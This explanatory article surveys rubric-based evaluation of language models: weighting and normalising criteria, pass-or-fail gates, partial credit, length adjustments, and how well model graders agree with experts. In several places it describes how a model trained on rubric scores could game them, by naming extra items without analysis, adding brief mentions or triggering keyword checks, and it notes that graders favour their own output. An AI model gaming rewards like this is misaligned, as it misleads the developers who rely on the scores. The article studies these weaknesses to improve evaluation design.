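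Now suppose the expert rewrites the fault as a positive criterion that gives 8 points for avoiding it. The positive weights then add up to 28. The faulty answer still earns 13 points from the other criteria and none from this one, so it scores 13/28, or 0.46. Its score has nearly doubled, even though the answer is the same. The sound answer rises only from 0.85 to 0.89.

Experts word the same requirement either as a reward for including something or as a penalty for leaving it out. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench rubric for a question about neck pain. One criterion takes away 5 points if the answer "does not advise on seeking professional help" when symptoms such as tingling get worse. If the criterion had instead given 5 points for including the advice, every answer short of full marks would have scored higher. PRBench's rule that a criterion should describe something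 present in the answer reduces this problem, because it gives experts less choice of wording.

Akyürek and colleagues also propose a formula that removes the effect, which they call min-normalized scoring. It measures how far an answer's total lies between the lowest and highest totals that the rubric allows:

min-normalized score = (total − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

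With the original wording, the lowest possible total is −8 and the highest is 20. The faulty answer's total is 5, so it scores (5 + 8) / (20 + 8) = 13/28 = 0.46. With the positive wording, the answer's total is 13, the lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is 28, which again gives 13/28. Rewording the fault adds 8 to all three totals, so the differences between them stay the same.

The drawback is that a blank answer now scores 8/28, or 0.29, just because it doesn't contain the fault. Both formulas rank the answers to a single question in the same order, but they can rank models differently when a benchmark averages scores over many questions. Suppose model X writes the faulty answer here and scores 0.90 on another question, whose rubric has no negative criteria. Model Y writes the sound answer here and scores 0.35 on the other question. Y leads by 0.60 to 0.575 under the standard formula,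 but X leads by 0.68 to 0.62 under the min-normalized one.

PRBench uses the standard formula for overall results and the min-normalized formula to compare models within a category, such as legal accuracy. The standard formula would require dividing by zero on questions where all the criteria in a category are negative.

### When small points outweigh an essential one

Both formulas let an answer make up for a missed criterion by meeting others. If a rubric has one essential criterion weighted +10 and ten minor ones weighted +3 each, the maximum is 40 points. An answer that misses the essential criterion but meets all the minor ones scores 30/40, or 0.75, while one that meets the essential criterion and three minor ones scores only 19/40, or 0.475. The essential criterion would need a weight above 30 to outweigh the ten minor ones combined, but neither PRBench's scale nor ResearchRubrics'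 goes that high.

*Not All Criteria Matter* gives a small example of the same thing. With equal weights, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than one that names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

Expert-written rubrics can have the same problem. In the 60 that Aich and colleagues examined, an answer that failed one essential criterion but met all the others could still get 95% of the points on average. That is a worst case, because they picked the essential criterion with the smallest weight, and their simulated panel considered most criteria essential. But in a long rubric, failing even a criterion with the maximum weight may lower the score only slightly. An answer to the treasury question that meets every criterion except defining a point of failure gets 114 of 124 points, or 92%.

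*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the weighted score changed. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it. A model trained on such scores could learn to name extra items without analyzing them.

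### Protecting the essential criteria

The simplest remedy is a pass-or-fail condition, often called a gate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, reduces the weighted score to 0 if the agent misses any mandatory requirement. In a manufacturing task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine and scores 0 if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, however close the shape is to the target. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives a score of 0 for any safety-critical error.

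Gates suit errors that make the rest of the answer worthless. They also magnify mistakes by the grader and the expert. If a model grader marks each essential criterion correctly 95% of the time and a rubric has six of them, a perfect answer passes all six only about 74% of the time (0.95^6). With a gate in PRBench's New Hampshire rubric, an answer that relied on a later ruling instead of *Glik v. Cunniffe* would score 0 rather than lose 10 points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly softer gate, which gives 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion outright or only partly meets two.

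A less drastic option is to cap the score of any answer that misses an essential criterion at, say, 0.40. A cap can also limit how much the minor criteria contribute in total. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, does this by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the score. Adding more formatting criteria divides formatting's share further but doesn't increase it. When all 129 criteria apply, getting the final calculation right is worth 10.36% of the score, and using the correct file type is worth 0.08%.

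The table shows each remedy applied to the rubric with one essential and ten minor criteria. In the fourth row, the minor criteria together make up half the score.

| Method | Misses the essential point, meets all ten others | Makes the essential point, meets three others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| Pass-or-fail condition | 0 | 0.475 |
| Cap of 0.40 without the essential point | 0.40 | 0.475 |
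| Minor criteria limited to half the score | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Separate reporting | Essential 0/1, minor 10/10 | Essential 1/1, minor 3/10 |

Reporting mandatory and optional criteria separately avoids deciding how many minor points an essential one is worth. Sharma and colleagues argue for it because an answer that scores 60% overall can have dangerous gaps or can be sound but lack polish. In their results, most failures to do what the user explicitly asked were on mandatory criteria, while most missed implicit requirements were optional. A bank choosing a model would probably care more about the first kind of failure. But two scores don't produce a ranking, and reinforcement learning needs a single reward.

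Readers also have to check how a score was calculated. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares models on several health benchmarks, with all results on a scale from 0 to 100. On HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots, the score is an average that gives credit for partial success. On PhysicianBench, it is the percentage of cases in which the model passed every checkpoint, so a model that passed nine of ten checkpoints in every case would score 0.

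A developer can also group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets the whole group. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this without changing the criteria, naming an extra item no longer raised the score, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8 points. Grouping also has the same drawback as bundling, because an answer that meets most of the criteria in a group gets no credit for them.

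Some criteria should count only if an answer also meets others. Suppose a chatbot advises the owner against moving her warehouse, but only because the legal fees are high. The answer meets the adviser's criterion for the recommendation, but it doesn't mention the five-year condition that makes the recommendation right. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises ordinary weighted sums for ignoring such dependencies and accounts for them with a graph of the criteria. The adviser could get much of the benefit by changing her criterion to "advises against the transfer because the planned sale would end the relief".

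### Rubrics written as programs

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) turns the rubric into a short Python program, which can express rules that a list of weights can't. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can switch to a separate set of checks that rewards alternatives to penicillin and penalises recommending amoxicillin without a warning. Anyone who can read the code can see how the program scored an answer.

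In the experiments, three AI models converted written criteria into programs, which then chose one answer from each pair without a model grader. For each collection, the table compares the best of the nine versions with two alternatives. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Collection | Written criteria, small model grader | Best program | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 52% | 53% | 64% |
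| ArgQuality (arguments) | 76% | 91% | 90% |
| HelpSteer (general questions) | 62% | 75% | 79% |

The fastest set of programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for the model grader. But a different version performed best on each collection, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use. On HealthBench, 53% of 255 pairs is not clearly better than guessing. The programs there were also based on five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, rather than the physicians' criteria for each conversation, so the experiments provide little evidence about turning a detailed expert rubric into code.

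The programs' checks were often superficial. One program for judging arguments searches for words such as "because" and "therefore", which a bad argument can also contain. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to trigger the checks without improving its answers. They also found a program that set the maximum score at 20 points, but its positive parts added up to 19, so a perfect answer would get 95%.

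A more promising approach for expert work may be to have a model grader decide whether an answer meets each criterion and a program only combine the marks. The tax adviser could then write a rule that gives no credit for the recommendation unless the answer also states the five-year condition. She would still need to test the rule on a few answers, because a mistake in the code would affect every score.

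### Partial credit

In the calculations so far, an answer receives either all of a criterion's weight or none of it. ResearchRubrics also lets the grader mark a criterion as partially satisfied, for half the weight. Sharma and colleagues scored three research agents twice, once with these half marks and once counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

| Research agent | With partial credit | Without | Difference |
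|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.067 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 | 0.079 |

A partial mark earns half a criterion's weight, so Gemini's gain of 0.062 from partial credit means that it partly met criteria worth roughly 12% of the available points, after subtracting any faults that were partly present. Partial credit didn't change the order of the agents, but the weakest gained the most. A reader who compared OpenAI's score with partial credit (0.664) to Gemini's score without it (0.615) would wrongly rank OpenAI higher.

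Removing partial credit can make grading more lenient. If an answer partly shows a fault and that counts as "not satisfied", the answer loses no points for it. Suppose the faulty answer from the earlier example shows its −8 fault only in part. It scores (10 + 3 − 4) / 20, or 0.45, with partial credit and 13/20, or 0.65, without it.

Half marks also make graders agree less often, but without them many answers get the same score, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out. Splitting a criterion can avoid both problems. An answer that names three of the four steps in the treasury rubric gets 0 of the 10 points, or 5 with half marks. If the expert splits the criterion into four, worth 3, 3, 2 and 2 points, the same answer gets 7 or 8, and the grader still makes only yes-or-no decisions.

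### The advantage of long answers

Long answers tend to score higher on rubrics. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between a report's length and its score, so length would account for only about 6–8% of the variation in scores. Perplexity's agent had the lowest correlation and the lowest scores, and its reports averaged about 1,800 words, compared with 7,500 for Gemini's.

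Longer reports may score higher because they contain more of what the criteria ask for. A report that covers side effects, costs and alternatives needs more words than one that covers only side effects, and it deserves more points. Graders may also favour length itself, even when they mark one criterion at a time, perhaps because a long report is more likely to contain something that resembles the required point. Sharma and colleagues think the first explanation accounts for much of the correlation between length and score, but they say that separating the two would take an experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same.

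Length doesn't guarantee a high score. On PRBench's finance questions, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. But the standard formula deducts points for padding only if the rubric has a criterion against it. Without one, a model can add a paragraph that might meet another criterion and lose no points for the extra text the user has to read.

HealthBench Professional deals with this by adjusting each score for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

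adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, one of 3,000 loses 2.9 points out of 100, and one of 1,000 gains 2.9. The KMed-31B model's answers averaged about 4,400 characters, which lowered its score by roughly 7 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 3,100 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.

The adjustment discourages long digressions more than brief additions. If the treasury rubric used it, an extra 1,000 characters would lower the score by the equivalent of 3.6 of the rubric's 124 points. Explaining the surcharge on new trades earns only 3 points, so an explanation of that length wouldn't be worth including. A 150-character sentence that met the same criterion would lose about half a point and gain three. A model could still raise its score by mentioning each minor detail briefly.

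The scoring formula can also make answers too short. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers grouped 525 of its answers by length. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out points that the rubric required. Those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The developers then instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, basing this target partly on the scoring formula as well as on what clinicians needed.

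The right length depends on the task. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses the median answer length of the ten models it tests as its reference length, which was 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. That fits the cases better than a fixed number, but if all ten models write overly long answers, the reference length will be too long as well. An expert could set the length instead. The tax adviser, for example, knows roughly how long a letter to the owner should be.

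## Grading answers and measuring agreement

Once a rubric has criteria, weights and a formula, someone has to read each answer and decide which criteria it meets. Experts can do this, but slowly. Lawyers in the JudgmentBench study took 4.73 minutes per answer. At that rate, grading PRBench's 20 models once on 1,100 questions would take about 1,700 hours and cost roughly $156,000 at $90 an hour.

Developers therefore usually have a model grade the answers. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, gives the grader the case, the answer and one criterion at a time. The grader replies "true" or "false" with a short reason for each of the 30 criteria. If the program can't read a reply, the criterion counts as "not met".

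To check a model grader, a developer has experts mark a sample of the answers it graded and compares their marks with the model's. At least two experts need to mark each answer in the sample, because with only one, the developer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the ​question is one on which experts disagree.

### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of marks on which two graders agree. It is easy to understand but can be high by chance. If most answers meet most criteria, two graders who nearly always mark "met" will agree most of the time, even if they never notice the same fault.

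Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader marks "met":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Macro F1 looks at each kind of mark separately. For "not met", precision is the share of the grader's "not met" marks that the expert shares, and recall is the share of the expert's "not met" marks that the grader also gives. F1 combines the two:

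F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer mark counts as much as the common one.

Suppose the tax adviser and a model grader both mark 100 criteria for a set of mostly good answers and another 100 for a set of mixed quality.

| | Mostly good answers | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "met" | 88 | 45 |
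| Both mark "not met" | 2 | 45 |
| Only the adviser marks "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the grader marks "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

In the first set, the adviser and the grader each mark 93 of the 100 criteria as met, so chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or 87%. The adviser finds seven unmet criteria, and the grader marks only two of those as unmet. A grader that marked everything as met without reading the answers would have a higher percentage agreement, 93%, but a kappa of 0.

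Real experts can also agree on a high percentage of verdicts and still have a kappa near 0. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics for Japan, then had two physicians review each criterion. The physicians gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the criteria. But both approved 93.6% unchanged, so they agreed on only about one of the 65 criteria that either of them wanted to change, and kappa for these reviews would be close to 0. When the physicians used the criteria to mark answers, they agreed on only 75.6% of the marks, but kappa was 0.51, which is better agreement once chance is taken into account. For the same reason, PRBench's 93.9% acceptance rate for its criteria is weak evidence of how consistently experts would apply them.

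Kappa depends on how often graders give each mark, so a kappa from a set of mostly good answers isn't directly comparable with one from a mixed set.

### Do model graders agree with experts?

To choose a grader for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models mark GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. They compared each model's marks with each expert's and averaged the results.

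| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The two better models score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so there is no clear winner. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. A kappa of 0.59 is "moderate" on the scale researchers usually use, which is modest for criteria the project had checked for objectivity.

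In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues compared three model graders' marks on 303 reports from three research agents with those of nine annotators, whom they loosely call experts. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was between 0.72 and 0.76 when graders could mark a criterion only as met or not met, but between 0.53 and 0.57 when they could also choose "partially satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a grader guessing at random among evenly spread marks would get 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. Still, the drop is another reason to split criteria rather than give partial credit.

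A model grader can also look better than it is if a study compares it with the experts' majority verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge whether short answers to 200 medical questions were correct. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. When the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average rose to 0.709, because a majority cancels out many individual errors. The best of nine model graders, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority. The fair comparison is with 0.709 rather than 0.612, because both 0.694 and 0.709 measure agreement with a majority.

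In ClinConsensus, a much larger test, two groups of 90 and 45 physicians marked the same answers by 11 models, which gave 82,500 pairs of marks. Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers. The main model grader, GPT-5.1, averaged 0.759 against the two groups, so it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other. But it was much stricter, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the physicians.

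A small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on about 52,000 marks from physicians did better still, at 0.826. Like a majority vote, training on many people's marks may average out their individual habits. It may also teach the model habits that these physicians share.

### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

These figures show how often experts disagree but not why. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (February 2026), Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find the reasons. To check its model grader, HealthBench includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an AI answer and one of 34 criteria that apply to many conversations.

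The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked "met" 77% of the time, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the grader's macro F1 of 0.709 reflects the physicians' marks more than the model, because no grader can match contradictory marks.

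They then asked what explains the variation in the marks. If some physicians were simply stricter than others, knowing who had graded an answer would help predict the mark. If some criteria were harder to meet, knowing the criterion would help. A statistical model split the variance accordingly:

| What explains the mark | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded it | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
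| Neither | 81.8% |

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in whether answers meet a criterion. The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of the disagreement. Two physicians who mark the same case differ about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement over the same answer therefore makes up about 60% of the total variance, and real differences between answers account for much of the rest.

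The obvious remedies would do little to reduce disagreement among physicians. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly. Knowing which criterion is being graded helps to predict whether an answer passes, but explains only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that call for a value judgement than about purely factual ones.

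Physicians disagreed more often about borderline answers than about clearly good ones. They split on 1.9% of cases where the answer had met almost every criterion, and on 38.5% where it had met fewer than half. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since physicians can't disagree about an answer they all pass, but a smaller difference remained after the researchers accounted for that.

Missing information also mattered. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would remove it, as when a question is ambiguous or a fact about the patient is missing, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer.

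| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of a dispute by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Physicians can easily agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unsettled. But if a parent asks about a dose of medicine without giving the child's age, one physician may fail any answer that doesn't ask for the age, while another accepts sensible general advice.

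This supports the earlier advice to fill the gaps in a task, or to say in the rubric how an answer should handle them. But it is only an association, because nobody added the missing facts and had the physicians mark the answers again. The type of uncertainty also explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, partly because of how HealthBench collected its marks. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians graded the answer, so there is no majority when they disagree. No physician marked the same case twice, so it's unclear whether some disputes are slips that the same person wouldn't repeat. In a breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined a borderline sample repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

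### Correctness and communication

How well experts agree also depends on what they are judging. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) had three medical experts rate 59 answers from a chatbot for pregnant women in India on a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less heavily than large ones.

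| | Experts with each other | Model grader with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Communication | 0.14 | 0.045 |

The experts barely agreed beyond chance on communication, which covered readability, flow and tone. The sample is small, and only 18 of the answers had ratings from all three experts. The raw scores were also closer than one would expect from these figures. The grader's communication score was within half a point of the experts' average for 74% of the answers, about as often as an expert's was. When most answers get similar scores, even small differences produce a low kappa.

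Other fields show a similar pattern. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model graders agreed with the majority of human experts 78–84% of the time on which research plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on which was clearer about how to carry out the work.

At the other extreme, two more specialists re-graded 1,127 of the marks in *ProfBench*, and agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. Many ProfBench criteria name an exact figure or fact, and only 3% concern style. As with acceptance rates, a developer could raise agreement by deleting the disputed criteria, but the rubric would no longer cover whether a frightened patient could follow the advice.

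### Are rubric scores falsely precise?

Critics can fairly object that a rubric turns disputed judgements into a number that looks like a measurement. Suppose two physicians grade an answer against 20 equally weighted criteria and disagree on 22% of them, which is four or five criteria. If the disagreements go in random directions, the two scores will typically differ by about 10 points out of 100, so scores of 62 and 65 give a reader almost no evidence about which of two answers is better.

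Averaging over many tasks removes most of this random error. Over 1,000 such tasks, the typical difference between the two physicians' averages would shrink to about 0.3 points. But averaging does not remove a consistent difference. GPT-5.1 would still mark about 14 percentage points fewer criteria as met than the stricter group of physicians, however many cases it graded for ClinConsensus.

The usual reply is that experts disagree whatever method they use, and a rubric at least shows where. Suppose two tax advisers grade advice to the owner with the warehouse, using a rubric worth 40 points. They agree that the answer earns 24 points but split on a criterion worth 6, "gives at least one way to keep the relief". One adviser accepts the line "careful timing of the sale may help" as a suggestion to postpone the sale, and the other finds it too vague. The rubric shows a developer that the advisers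 agree on the tax and disagree about one sentence, whereas two overall grades would show only that they differed.

This reply works only if the developer collects and keeps more than one set of marks. PRBench's published scores come from a single model grader, run three times, and their error bars show how much the scores vary between runs, not how much two lawyers' marks would have differed. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that benchmarks should keep the full spread of physicians' marks, so that readers can tell an answer that every physician fails from one that only a majority fails.

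In their results, physicians mostly disagreed over particular combinations of answer and criterion, not over a few badly written criteria that experts could rewrite. A developer who finds a dispute about one answer can therefore infer little about the next. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the most contested parts of several rubrics, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably improve.

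The objection is therefore strongest against a single score that doesn't show that some criteria are disputed. A developer can answer much of it by calculating the score twice, counting the disputed criteria first as unmet and then as met. In the tax example, the answer would score between 0.60 (24/40) and 0.75 (30/40), so another answer that scored 0.68 would be neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

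### Biases that agreement can hide

A model grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still distort a comparison between models. Suppose two experts disagree on 20% of marks, in no particular direction. If a grader also disagrees with them on 20% of marks, but always in favour of one company's model, it could raise that model's score by 20 points.

ProfBench measures this kind of bias. For each of three models, it subtracts the percentage of criteria the experts marked as met from the percentage the grader marked as met, then takes the gap between the highest and lowest results. GPT-4.1 overrated all three models by 4.6 to 5.5 percentage points, a gap of only 0.9, which would hardly affect a ranking. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning agreed slightly better with the experts overall, but it underrated two other companies' models by 5.0 and 5.6 points and OpenAI's o3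 by only 0.5. This 5.1-point gap favours o3, which has the same developer as GPT-5.

Letting a grader reason for longer generally improved its agreement with experts but also increased this bias. For GPT-5-nano, a small model, the gap grew from 1.8 points with low reasoning effort to 5.0 with high effort.

Precise criteria don't stop models from favoring their own output either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether programs passed particular tests, then checked the judgments against the results of running the code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when a program failed a test, it was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure if it had written the program itself. GPT-5 made few mistakes in total, so this ratio reflects a small number of missed failures. One possible reason for the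 difference is that a model that misinterprets a problem when writing code makes the same mistake when grading it.

On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and it was worse for negative criteria and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' marks for these answers, so they used the majority verdict of five models as the standard.

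Philipp and colleagues found similar favouritism by comparing graders on identical answers. Four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B was harder on its own answers. Most models also favoured answers by related models. A developer that grades its products with its own model should expect to overstate their quality, and can reduce this bias by using another company's model as the grader.

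Correcting for a grader's general strictness is harder, because strictness varies by field. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), model graders were too lenient, often accepting a legal concept that resembled the right one. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a study of Chinese online consultations, model graders were stricter than physicians, giving scores about 7 points lower. The model graders of research plans were also stricter than the human experts.

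Model graders may also lack knowledge that experts take for granted. Jha and colleagues found that an early version of their grader agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down answers that expressed uncertainty and treated India's medical guidelines as errors. Giving it the relevant guideline passages improved agreement substantially. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters judged language learners' essays against the usual standard of such essays. The models, which hadn't seen that population, all erred in the same direction. They may have applied the rubric too literally, but the study couldn't rule out other explanations, such as a tendency to avoid top marks.

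Experts also know when to decline to grade. Philipp and colleagues let graders abstain if they lacked the knowledge to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less, and two of the strongest never did. When a hospital physician abstains, the developer can have a specialist such as a cardiologist grade the answer, but a model's guess looks like any other grade.

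Using several model graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine graders are worth just over two independent ones, and that the best single grader beat the panel. Panels do reduce self-preference. It fell, but didn't disappear, when Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from different families.

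Comparing a model grader with experts can't reveal biases they share. In the JudgmentBench study, lawyers preferred answers partly because they were longer. A model grader that also favored longer answers would agree with the lawyers more often as a result. One way to test for a shared blind spot is to insert a known error into a good answer and see whether the score falls. Pan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Rubrics Fail* to find faults that medical rubrics miss.

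### Cheaper and simpler graders

A cheaper grader can match a more expensive one. ProfBench tested more than 40 models as graders on half of its collection, scoring each by its macro F1 minus its bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.2 and cost $41.46. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, matched that score for $0.70, using high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style criteria and low effort for the rest. The researchers chose that rule after seeing the results on the same data, so it may do slightly worse on new tasks.

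Simpler instructions can help too. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research institute RAND, compared five ways of having a model score open-ended answers. The study used five models and four collections of answers that experts had already graded. The simplest method, which gives the grader a single rubric, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, the largest and most reliable improvement. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, while using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

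More elaborate methods did worse, including criteria decomposition, which splits the grading into separate criteria, much as HealthBench and PRBench do. More criteria therefore don't necessarily make scores more accurate. This doesn't show that expert-written criteria are useless, because RAND measured the accuracy of the score, and developers still need the separate marks to find out why an answer failed.

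In the legal study, by contrast, model graders agreed with each other more when they marked separate legal issues than when they gave one overall rating, even though the prompt for the overall rating included the rubric and the court's judgment. Both results could be right, because graders can agree with each other without being accurate.

A compromise is to show the grader all the criteria at once and ask for a mark on each. For the treasury question, this takes one request per answer instead of 17. Pombal and colleagues found slightly less self-preference with this method than when the grader marked one criterion at a time. Dev and colleagues suggest trying a list of items for small models or long rubrics, but found no consistent advantage overall. The easiest way to choose is to run both versions on answers that at least two experts have already marked, and compare the errors for each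 company's models as well as the average error.

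## Having models write the criteria

Training a model, rather than only testing it, may require rubrics for thousands of questions. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had models write 49,046 criteria for 5,166 questions, most of them medical. At the 1.1 hours per criterion that ResearchRubrics needed, people would have taken about 54,000 hours, which would cost nearly $5 million at $90 an hour. Models are far cheaper. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 requests to model graders, and writing a rubric by a simple method takes fewer than ten requests.

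A model can do anything from checking an expert's wording to writing the whole rubric. Developers pay experts for their judgement, and the cheapest options leave out the most of it.

### Checking and rewording an expert's criteria

In the least automated arrangement, an expert writes the criteria and a model checks their form. The model can flag a criterion that bundles several requirements or one that has confusing negative wording. One HealthBench criterion with such wording is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. In a trial by Han and Kim, two model graders marked it as met for an answer that consisted only of questions. One of them had correctly explained that the answer failed, then gave the wrong mark.

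Letting the model change the wording is riskier. Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the ResearchRubrics criteria, and also tested a version in which a model had expanded each criterion with more qualifiers and examples. The table shows how well a model grader agreed with human annotators, measured by macro F1.

| Research agent | Expert criteria | With short examples | After expansion by a model |
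|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |

The examples added one to three points, and the expansion then removed 19 to 22. That left the grader little better than random guessing, which would score about 0.50. The pattern was the same with partial credit, where expansion removed 15 to 19 points.

Sharma and colleagues think the expansion shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If a model expanded the tax adviser's criterion about the five-year condition to also require citing the statute and listing the exceptions, an answer that only stated the condition correctly would no longer pass. But the figures may overstate the damage. People seem to have marked answers against the original criteria, so even a sensible new requirement would have lowered agreement.

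Han and Kim tested more careful rewriting in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote only the clauses on which five graders from three companies disagreed most. On a collection of news summaries, this raised the graders' agreement with each other from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Rewriting the same number of other clauses left agreement at 0.572, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the correlation between the graders' scores and experts' ratings did not detectably change (0.501 before, 0.494 after). On HealthBench and a collection of chatbot conversations, neither the graders' agreement with each other nor their agreement with experts clearly improved.

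Han and Kim also had the editor reword each rubric once, but did not tell it where the graders disagreed or allow it to add anything new. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 in all three collections.

These results are consistent with each other if a rewrite's effect depends on whether it changes the requirement. Expansion probably added demands the expert had never made. The cautious rewrite added none, so it did little harm. It also helped little, because an unclear clause can have several meanings and the editor couldn't know which one people had in mind. Five graders can all adopt the editor's reading and still be wrong. An expert's own examples help because they show which reading she meant. The two studies used different rubrics and graders, so this explanation still needs a direct test. Han and Kim advise using graders' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using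 human labels or the original instructions to settle the meaning.

### Drafts that experts revise

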